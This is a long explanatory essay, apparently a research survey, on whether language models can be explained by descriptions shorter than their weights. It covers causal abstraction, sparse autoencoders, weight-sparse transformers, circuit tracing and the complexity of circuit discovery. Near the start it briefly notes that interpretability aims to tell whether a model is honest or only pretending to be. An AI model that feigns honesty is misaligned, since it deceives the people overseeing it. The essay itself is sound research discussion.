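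Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still wants to understand networks fully, and he thinks the field has made steady progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits. He argues that understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly suggests that an ambitious programme might one day guarantee that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what the pragmatic programme could offer that is comparable.

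Anthropic's position in 2025 was somewhere between the two. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. That goal is very ambitious, but it doesn't require explaining everything a model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a real MRI scan can't trace a thought neuron by neuron either, and take the comparison as support for their own approach.

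In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published their attempt to take apart a whole language model. The model had about 300 times as many weights as the network that does clock arithmetic, but about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla.

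## Can a description leave out detail and still be exact?

An account of how an engine turns a car's wheels leaves out the seats, but this doesn't make anything in it false. An idealization such as the ideal gas law, by contrast, includes a false assumption. Defenders of complete reverse engineering can use this difference against the size claim. A description that mentions only a few of a network's variables, and is exactly right about those, could be far shorter than the file of weights without being an approximation. They would still have to show that the description fits the network and leaves out nothing that matters.

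### A chip with every wire known

Lindsay's proposal to test neuroscientists' tools on artificial networks had a precedent in an experiment on a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced every connection among its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip with a level of access that neuroscientists don't have to a brain, recording or disabling any part of it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

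They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 stopped none. Some of the others stopped only one game when removed. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, so it would be careless to conclude that one of these was specific to Donkey Kong. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

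Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of the paper's five examples was directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly detected the effect of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic), but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

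Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them would not know how the chip adds two numbers.

Yet engineering students learn a short description of the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. To add two numbers, it sends them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders that each handle one binary digit, each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The designers worked with layers like these, and a student can stop at any of them. A student also needs to learn the one-digit adder only once, although the chip has several copies.

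A description of the chip at the level of instructions leaves out every transistor and is still exact. A register holds a number from 0 to 255, and in the chip's ordinary mode of arithmetic larger sums wrap round at 256. On a working chip, adding 100 to 200 therefore always gives 44 (300 − 256). Jonas and Kording mention one standard for understanding a part, which is to describe it so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. That standard fits this case well, because a replacement adder has to produce the same sums but can have quite different transistors inside.

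The methods failed even though a short description of the chip existed, so failure to find one for a trained network is weak evidence that none exists. But the chip is a favourable case, because a small team designed it in separate units, and training doesn't require a network to have separate units. Jonas and Kording also tested the methods under difficult conditions, since they recorded only the start of each game. They thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

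### Complete for a question

How much a description can leave out depends on what someone wants to know. In "Are More Details Better?" (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan treat an explanation as an answer to why one thing happened rather than another. Kohar, in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their definition of a complete mechanism as one that contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to that contrast. A factor is constitutively relevant if it is a working part of the thing being explained, not just an earlier cause. Craver and Kaplan call this standard of completeness Salmon-completeness, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

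The chip's addition is a simple example. It gave 44 rather than 300 because a register has eight binary digits and can't hold a number above 255. It gave 44 rather than 45 because the add instruction also adds a carry digit left over from earlier arithmetic, and that digit was 0 rather than 1. The size of the register doesn't help explain this second contrast. Each explanation is complete for its own question, and mentioning the carry wouldn't improve the explanation of why the chip didn't give 300.

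Leaving out an irrelevant detail can even make a claim more informative. The claim "Adding 100 to 200 gives 44 when the carry is 0" applies to every game. Ending it with "and Donkey Kong is running" would make it longer but limit it to one game.

Some critics complained that philosophers of mechanism treat any model with missing detail as unfinished. One of them, Arnon Levy, whom Kohar quotes, objected to calling Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse a sketch. The model predicts the impulse without describing the molecules behind it, and Levy argued that scientists may gain something by leaving out structure on purpose. Craver and Kaplan reply that they want more of the relevant details, not just more details.

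According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation will often be very unwieldy and that people have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out. This practical defense is a much weaker answer to Bonini's paradox than the claim that the missing details are irrelevant, which would make the short explanation already complete. If people leave details out only because the complete explanation would be unwieldy, the critics are right about complete explanations.

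Craver and Kaplan's definition also helps less with complete reverse engineering than with a single question, because "everything the network does" covers an enormous number of contrasts. Jonas and Kording's experiment tested only three games, yet more than half of the chip's transistors were each needed for at least one game to start. An explanation that answered every question about the chip would have to cover nearly all of its transistors, and it could be short only because the same few designs recur across the chip.

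Even the chip's official description had gaps. Each instruction is a number from 0 to 255, and the manual defined only 151 of these 256 numbers. Most of the others also do something, because the wiring responds to any number, and some programmers used them. Explaining what those programs do requires going back to the wiring.

### Change a part, then translate

A critic can fairly ask how anyone would know that a simple description matches a network's internal steps and not just its outputs. Causal abstraction is a precise answer to this question. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as a relation between a detailed model, L, and a simple one, H. It requires two translations. The first, τ, turns states of the detailed model into states of the simple one. The second, ω, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. H is exact if, for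 every change i that ω can translate,

τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i)

A researcher can change part of the network, let it run and translate the result into the terms of the simple model, or she can translate the change first, make it in the simple model and let that run. The simple model is exact only if both procedures end in the same state.

The version most useful for networks sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model. Any that remain go into a group of "forgotten" variables. Many detailed states can translate into a single simple one, so the translation loses information. Geiger and colleagues compare this to a computer's hardware and the assembly code it runs, and they call the assembly code "fully precise, but less detailed".

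Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then add the third. As a simple model, this is

S = x + y

w = z

output = S + w

A very small network that works in this way could have four middle units:

p = x + 2y

q = x

r = z

t = x + y

output = ½p + ½q + r

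The weight from t to the output is zero, so t has no effect and the translation leaves it out. The translation is S = ½p + ½q and w = r. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units p, q and r are 5, 1 and 3. These translate to S = 3 and w = 3, and the output is 6.

Geiger and colleagues test the simple model with a swap they call an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records p = 14 and q = 4. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces p and q with the recorded values. The output is 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. The matching change in the simple model sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves w at 3, which also gives 12.

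That swap is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that added the last two numbers first, or the first and the last, would also be expected to give 12, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is three higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Swapping in (4, 6, 9) is a better test because each order predicts a different result. Adding the first two numbers first should give 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, while starting with the last two should give 16, and starting with the first and the last should give 15. The network gives 8 + 2 + 3 = 13. With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million ordered pairs to try, and the description is exact only if every swap succeeds.

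The test also helps avoid mistakes that come from relying on correlation. Swapping t alone leaves the output at 6, even though t always equals x + y. A researcher who only looked for correlations would wrongly conclude that the network keeps the sum in t. Geiger and colleagues point out that probes, which are small models trained to read some property from a network's activations, can likewise find information that the network never uses.

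The description is exact even though it leaves out detail. The units p and q record the order of the first two numbers, 4 and 5, but in either order S is 9 and the two units together contribute 9 to the output.

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts "every baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT scored 88 per cent on the hardest test, and its internal steps partly matched a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network scored 46 per cent and showed no such match. Geiger and colleagues presented this as an answer to Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism, but a partial match falls short of an exact description.

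### Exact but nearly empty

Language models don't always separate their steps as neatly as the four-unit network, even when they add. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The network kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth layer and had added them all by the eleventh. Between those layers, the description "add the first two numbers first" passed more swaps than the descriptions with the other two orders, but none of the three was exact.

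The only description that passed every swap at every layer was that the network adds all three numbers in a single step. This description leaves out how the network gets from the numbers to their sum, so it could hardly fail. It is easy for a description to be exact when it claims almost nothing, so researchers have to consider how much it claims as well as how often it is right.

Pîslar and colleagues measure this by the share of inputs to which a description assigns some intermediate step. They also combine descriptions, since a network might use one method for some inputs and another for the rest. In a second task, GPT-2 small worked out whether short logical expressions were true. Single descriptions of one part of the task were exact for at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while a combination was exact for 75 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent of swaps to succeed, every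 description could cover all the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a description that passes 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A translation can also be too flexible. In the four-unit network, q is x. Let u = ½p − ½q + r. Then u always equals y + z, and the output always equals u + q, so a researcher who describes the network by u and q can claim that the network adds the last two numbers first. To swap in the value of u from (4, 6, 9), she leaves q at 1 and r at 3 and sets u to 15, which requires p to be 25. The output is 12.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 16, as her description predicts.

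Her swap is odd because p can be 25 when x is 1 only if y is 12, and the inputs stop at 9. She could avoid the problem by allowing only rotations, which turn the axes along which she measures the activations without stretching or skewing them. No rotation makes her description work in this network. Without a rule like this, two different orders of addition both pass every test.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that does the task, given a few assumptions. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. The inputs must also be countable, as strings of text are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps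 in the right order.

The proof relies on the translation doing nearly all the work. Every input leaves its own distinct activations, so a complicated enough translation can tell which input the network received. When a researcher swaps part of one run into another, the algorithm determines what the output should be. Some activations produce that output, and the translation can pair them with the swapped state. Every swap then succeeds because the translation already contains the right answers. (Hilary Putnam made a similar point about computation in general in 1988. If any mapping is allowed, even a rock can count as carrying out a computation.)

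A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other one. With a flexible translation, the algorithm passed every swap in untrained models, whose weights were still random, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training. An untrained model hasn't learned to track names, so the match must have come from the translation.

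In practice, the method sometimes fails. On another task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies its first input to an intermediate step, and no translation passed much more than half of the swaps. They think the translations weren't powerful enough. But a perfect score still proves little by itself, because an untrained network got one.

Conflicting explanations can pass even without elaborate translations. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network and found 85 parts that could each do the whole task. Each part had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. The two candidate algorithms together fitted the network in 159 different ways.

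One unit can have two interpretations. A unit that adds two inputs gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). If a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "yes", the unit detects that at least one input is 1, but with a threshold of 1.5 it detects that both are. "The unit counts the 1s" covers both interpretations, so some of the 45,000 interpretations may be partial versions of one fuller description. Others involve different parts of the network and are harder to combine.

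When Méloux and colleagues increased the middle layers from two units each to five, the median number of interpretations of a network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These networks are tiny, but Méloux and colleagues also examined part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 parts within it that each performed the task.

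None of this supports the size claim, since a network with thousands of exact short descriptions has at least one. It does leave researchers unsure which steps the network takes, but Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept a similar ambiguity in classical mechanics, where two formulations make the same predictions from different starting points. Researchers who only need to predict or control a network could accept it too.

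### What the restrictions cost

The usual restriction is to allow only linear translations, which use weighted sums of activations. This makes the test harder to pass. In the largest Pythia model, a linear translation scored almost perfectly only after full training, and its score roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear translation would miss. In their experiments with a network that compared pairs of inputs, linear translations did much worse in the third layer, while flexible ones still did nearly perfectly. We can't tell from the linear result alone whether the information was lost or had only changed form.

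Another safeguard is to test the translation on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation did badly. The check is sensible, but somebody has to decide how different the new cases should be. Their main experiment also tested translations on unseen sentences, and an untrained network still passed.

A researcher could also prefer the simplest translation that works, but there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Researchers argued over the same question for probes and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would pick out a single explanation, and they ask whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

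They suggest a stricter rule, that researchers should justify every omission by showing that the missing part has no effect that matters. This would be easy for t in the four-unit network. But if a network has 85 parts that can each do the whole task, an explanation of one would have to account for the other 84. The rule makes explanations more trustworthy by restoring some of the detail that abstraction was supposed to remove.

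Researchers can avoid the search by building in the structure they want. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network so that swaps have the results a chosen simple model predicts. The method requires having the simple model first, and nobody has one for everything a language model does.

All these translations also take up space. "Add the first two numbers, then the third" is one line, but it doesn't specify where the sum is inside GPT-2 small. To find it, Pîslar and colleagues searched for up to 256 directions among 4,608 activations, which take about 1.2 million numbers to write down. They got similar results with 64 directions, which take about 300,000. The whole model has about 124 million weights, so at that rate the translations for a few hundred variables would be as long as the model file. A shorter translation may well exist,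 since they weren't looking for the shortest one. But anyone who offers an exact abstraction as an answer to the size claim has to count the translation as well as the algorithm.

### What a language model would need

For a language model, the reply from abstraction works only if researchers can find groups of parts that affect one another weakly, or through a few quantities that are easy to describe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts Herbert Simon's 1969 work on "near decomposability" among the core ideas behind mechanistic explanation. In Simon's example, heat in a building spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for a few minutes each room is almost independent. Over a longer period, neighbouring rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures.

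The 6502 is like this because an adder affects the rest of the chip only through a few wires. In a transformer, every part reads from a shared set of activations and adds its results to it, so any part can in principle affect all the later ones. Researchers have to measure whether most of these effects are small enough to ignore.

Checking parts two at a time isn't enough. Jonas and Kording recorded 64 of the chip's transistors and found little or no correlation between most pairs. But when they treated the transistors as independent, they badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. For example, suppose two switches are set at random, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on and off otherwise. No pair is correlated, yet any two determine the third. Many weak connections can also add up to a strong effect. Researchers therefore have to vary the omitted parts together, as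 Bushnaq and colleagues did when they took apart their language model.

Few people expect a large model to divide up perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as *approximate* causal abstraction, in which the simple model and the network agree after most changes but not all. Approximate agreement may be good enough for many purposes, but it lacks the exactness that distinguished this reply from the defence of idealizations. A researcher whose description holds for 90 per cent of swaps still has to find out where it fails, like the judge whose rule matched the classifier for 90 per cent of defendants.

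## How large are the explanations that researchers have produced?

The one-line algorithm for addition in GPT-2 small came with about 1.2 million numbers that locate its steps in the network. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as part of an explanation before they compare its size with the network's.

Most published explanations are diagrams in which boxes stand for features and arrows show how one feature affects another. The diagram may be small, but nobody can use it without knowing what the boxes mean. A label such as "quote detector" only roughly describes a feature, whose exact definition is a long list of numbers specifying a direction in the activations.

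A complete explanation must also cover the behaviour that the diagram fails to explain. If a diagram accounts for 80 per cent of an output, explaining the whole output requires a correction. That correction may be longer than the diagram, just as a list of exceptions can be longer than the rule.

It also matters whether the diagram explains one prompt, one task such as closing quotation marks, or everything the network does. The formula for the network that does clock arithmetic is unusual because ten numbers cover every possible input. A diagram of one prompt may be useless for the next, and a thousand such diagrams don't make a short account of the network unless they share most of their parts.

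### The list of features

Suppose a layer of a language model has 4,096 activations, and researchers train a sparse autoencoder with a million features on them. Each feature needs 4,096 numbers to detect it in the activations and another 4,096 to write it back. The autoencoder therefore holds

2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8.2 billion numbers

A transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each word separately, typically expands the 4,096 activations to four times as many and then shrinks them again. It holds

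2 × 4,096 × 16,384 ≈ 134 million numbers

The autoencoder is about 60 times as large as the block whose activations it describes. It doesn't explain how the block works, because it only restates those activations in other terms. A million features is also not especially many. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The method is designed so that only a few of the features are active at once. If 100 are active on a given word, a researcher can record each one's place in the list (20 bits) and its strength (16 bits), which takes 3,600 bits in all. The original activations take 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 18 times as many. But the list of features itself takes 131 billion bits at 16 bits a number, so the method saves space overall only after about two million words.

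The autoencoder thus saves space compared with Gross's record of every calculation, but not compared with the file of weights, which is what the size claim is about.

Words are more compact than directions. Ten-word labels for all million features would total ten million words, or about 60 megabytes, while the feed-forward block takes 268 megabytes. But labels are much less precise. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that their descriptions of features are typically much too coarse to predict exactly how active a feature will be. They first thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could find this mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. If a feature responds to, say, harmful requests, nobody can test it on every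 possible request.

A poor choice of features can also make an explanation longer than it needs to be, even when all of a model's circuits are simple. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals by combining fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One of its circuits warns people with allergies about furry animals, and another stores a fact about elephants. In a diagram whose boxes are attributes, the allergy circuit needs one arrow and the elephant circuit needs fifty. In a diagram whose boxes are animals, the elephant circuit needs one arrow and the allergy circuit may need a thousand. Listing all 1,050 attributes and animals together doesn't help, because each activation then gets split between two descriptions of the same thing.

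Bushnaq's remedy is to decompose the weights instead of the activations, as he and his colleagues did in 2026. Their components add up to the original weights, so a complete list of them can't be shorter than the shortest description of those weights. An explanation can be shorter than that only if it covers a given input and that input needs only a few components.

### Networks trained to have few connections

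Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which removes their connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many other units.

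They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues searched automatically for the smallest set of parts that could do it alone. They froze every other part at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the input. The remaining parts had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They measured a circuit's size by its number of connections. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted Python equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the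 circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The complete circuit for quotation marks, described down to the individual weights, has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

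This explanation doesn't cover everything those units do, however. The four main components in the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. The other 32 presumably matter for other Python code. The gap is much wider for a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its simplified diagram has seven parts and four connections, but those parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the diagram have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the second.

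The description of the bracket circuit fits in a paragraph, but it still correctly predicted an error that the researchers hadn't known about. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far to measure how deeply nested the list is. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model forget the second bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that nobody had analyzed.

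Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely. They chose them because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly clear.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

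A file that stores only the non-zero weights also has to record where each one belongs. If one in a thousand weights remains, this takes about 11 bits per weight, in addition to 16 bits for its value. Gao and colleagues also gave the models a full table that adjusts the chance of each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the token before it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A complete description has to include them all, even though one sentence is enough to explain what the table does.

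These results are evidence against a strong form of the size claim, that even a simple behaviour in a language model needs a huge explanation. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers built these networks to have short explanations. To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with translations between their activations at every stage. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary and accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description."

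### One prompt at a time

Ameisen and colleagues built substitutes, called cross-layer transcoders, for the feed-forward blocks of two existing models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like a sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder uses many features, few of them active at once, but it predicts the blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

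The largest substitutes had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues don't give the number of weights in either model, but they estimate the resources needed to build a substitute with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma has 26 layers with 2,304 activations each, so each feature needs 2,304 numbers to read from the model and, on average, about 13 times as many to write to it. The substitute would therefore contain roughly 65 billion numbers, about 25 times as many as Gemma.

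This enormous substitute is still inexact. For the research model, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's in about half of the tests. The tests left out words that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many words are easy to guess. Even so, the critics predicted something close to this result, a description that is larger than the network and often makes different predictions.

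For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make their replacement model match the original exactly. They add back whatever the features missed as fixed corrections, and they keep the model's attention to earlier words as it was in the original run. They then draw a graph with a node for each active feature, correction, prompt word and likely output, and arrows showing how much one node adds to another. About 90 features are active on each word in the research model and 235 in Haiku, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows.

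Next they prune the graph. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of that influence. They then do something similar for the arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows. The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from nodes they have kept and can interpret. On one prompt, in which the model finishes the acronym of a made-up security group, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Removing more than three quarters of the nodes, which left 55, lowered the score only to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes still scored 0.58.

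The diagrams that readers see are even smaller, because the researchers group similar nodes by hand. When the model turns "National Digital Analytics Group" into an acronym, for example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, and the diagram shows them as one box. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. So nobody knows how complete the paper's shortest explanations are.

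The researchers tested the diagrams by changing features inside the real model. For instance, suppressing the features for "digital" weakened the features that prepare the model to write the letter D, as expected from the diagram. In broader tests, the effects of changes one layer later were fairly similar in the substitute model and the original, but the differences grew over further layers.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about 25 per cent of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the work. One reason is that the graphs don't explain the model's attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word rather than another.

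Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. Gao and colleagues call this progress but say that the resulting circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread across many attention heads. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from several other organisations have since reproduced and extended the graphs.

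Graphs of separate prompts are hard to combine into one account. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features in larger substitutes were even more specialised. A longer list of features therefore describes each prompt more accurately but makes all twelve harder to summarise.

Addition was an exception, because the researchers could cover the whole task. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to compute that the answer is around 92 and another to compute that it ends in 5, which together give 95. In the research model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. There are only 10,000 such sums, so there is about one feature for every three or four sums. A person who can carry a digit needs to know far less. This is some evidence that language models rely on a great many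 small rules, although a different set of features might give a simpler explanation.

### Why small errors in prediction matter

An explanation that recovers 98 per cent of a model's performance may leave out most of what makes the model good. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

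Suppose a model that predicts words only from how common they are has a loss of 7, and a large language model has a loss of 2. A researcher replaces part of the large model with her explanation of it, and the loss rises to 2.1. She has kept 98 per cent of the improvement from 7 to 2. But the early part of that improvement takes little training, since even a small model soon learns spelling and basic grammar. Near the end, even a slight improvement takes a lot of training.

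One way to judge the size of the explanation's error is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model with a loss of 2.1. Suppose that loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, which is close to what OpenAI researchers measured in 2020. Doubling the computation then lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and a model with loss L needs (2/L)²⁰ times as much computation as the original.

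| Loss with the explanation in place | Improvement recovered | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.03 | 99.4% | 74% |
| 2.10 | 98% | 38% |
| 2.20 | 96% | 15% |
| 2.50 | 90% | 1% |

The pattern holds whatever the rule and the starting points, though the exact figures change. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion among researchers, one participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent of the improvement would do no better than GPT-3.5, and wanted to check the figure. The worry is that the missing 2 per cent may include whatever makes an advanced model dangerous.

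Another participant thought this standard too strict. In their view, GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at every word, and a researcher could study those things directly. Replacing one part of a network also disturbs the others. If two parts normally cancel each other out, an approximate copy of one can cause a large error even when the explanation is nearly right. The first participant saw no reason to blame the method of replacement rather than the explanation.

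The discussion also covers research on an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words it shouldn't. A loose description of this job accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, but a more specific description accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent. This was the participants' best example of explaining a component on ordinary text, and it covers just one head in a small, old model.

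Sparse autoencoders look much worse when measured by equivalent training computation than by loss. When OpenAI's researchers put their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Bushnaq said this was the best result he knew of and guessed that most autoencoders recovered between 1 and 10 per cent of the training computation. These figures are for an autoencoder at one layer. A full account of the model would need autoencoders at many layers, and their errors would add up.

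In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he would bet that small changes to sparse autoencoders would not let researchers produce "succinct and human understandable explanations" that recovered more than 75 per cent of the training computation of a model's components. In the table, that threshold corresponds to a loss below about 2.03. His test is strict because the explanation itself has to make the predictions. An autoencoder could reproduce the activations perfectly and still fail if nobody could briefly describe its features.

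Greenblatt saw no clear reason why such explanations should be impossible, but he put the chance of complete success before AI greatly speeds up the research at about 5 per cent. The evidence since then mostly favours him, including the persistent errors that Nanda's team complained about. The sparse transformers and the 2026 work by Bushnaq and colleagues don't settle the bet, because neither is a small change to an autoencoder. Winning the bet wouldn't prove the size claim either, because a short explanation might exist that these methods can't find.

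### Small circuits can be hard to find

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some task, someone still has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this is for any possible method. They considered networks of plain layered units, like the feed-forward blocks in a transformer, and defined a sufficient circuit as a set of units that still gives the network's answer when all other units are removed.

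A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ sets of units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking one of these sets on a single input takes one run of the network, but there are far too many to check them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest.

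A circuit that has to work for every input is even harder to find, because checking just one candidate may mean trying an astronomical number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match a network on the researchers' test data but fail on other data.

The obvious shortcut, removing units one at a time and keeping only those whose removal changes the answer, can keep more units than necessary. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three units, which give 1, 5 and −5. The output is 1. Without the first unit it is 0, without the second it is −4, and without the third it is 6, so the shortcut keeps all three. But removing the second and third together leaves the output at 1, so the first unit is sufficient by itself.

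Adolfi and colleagues did find a more modest question that can be answered quickly. They ask for a sufficient circuit with at least one unit that it can't do without. If you delete a network's units one at a time in a fixed order, at some point deleting a single unit will usually change the answer, because the complete network gives the right answer and an empty one usually doesn't. The units left just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit, and the deleted unit is essential to it. This is useful to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. But if the tenth deletion from a network of 300 units changes the answer, the circuit still has 291 units.

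They argue that a popular automatic method, which tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect, actually addresses this easier question. That would explain circuits that work but contain many unnecessary parts.

These proofs are about the worst case. Training might produce networks in which small circuits are easy to find, just as people solve many NP-complete problems in practice when the examples are well behaved. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

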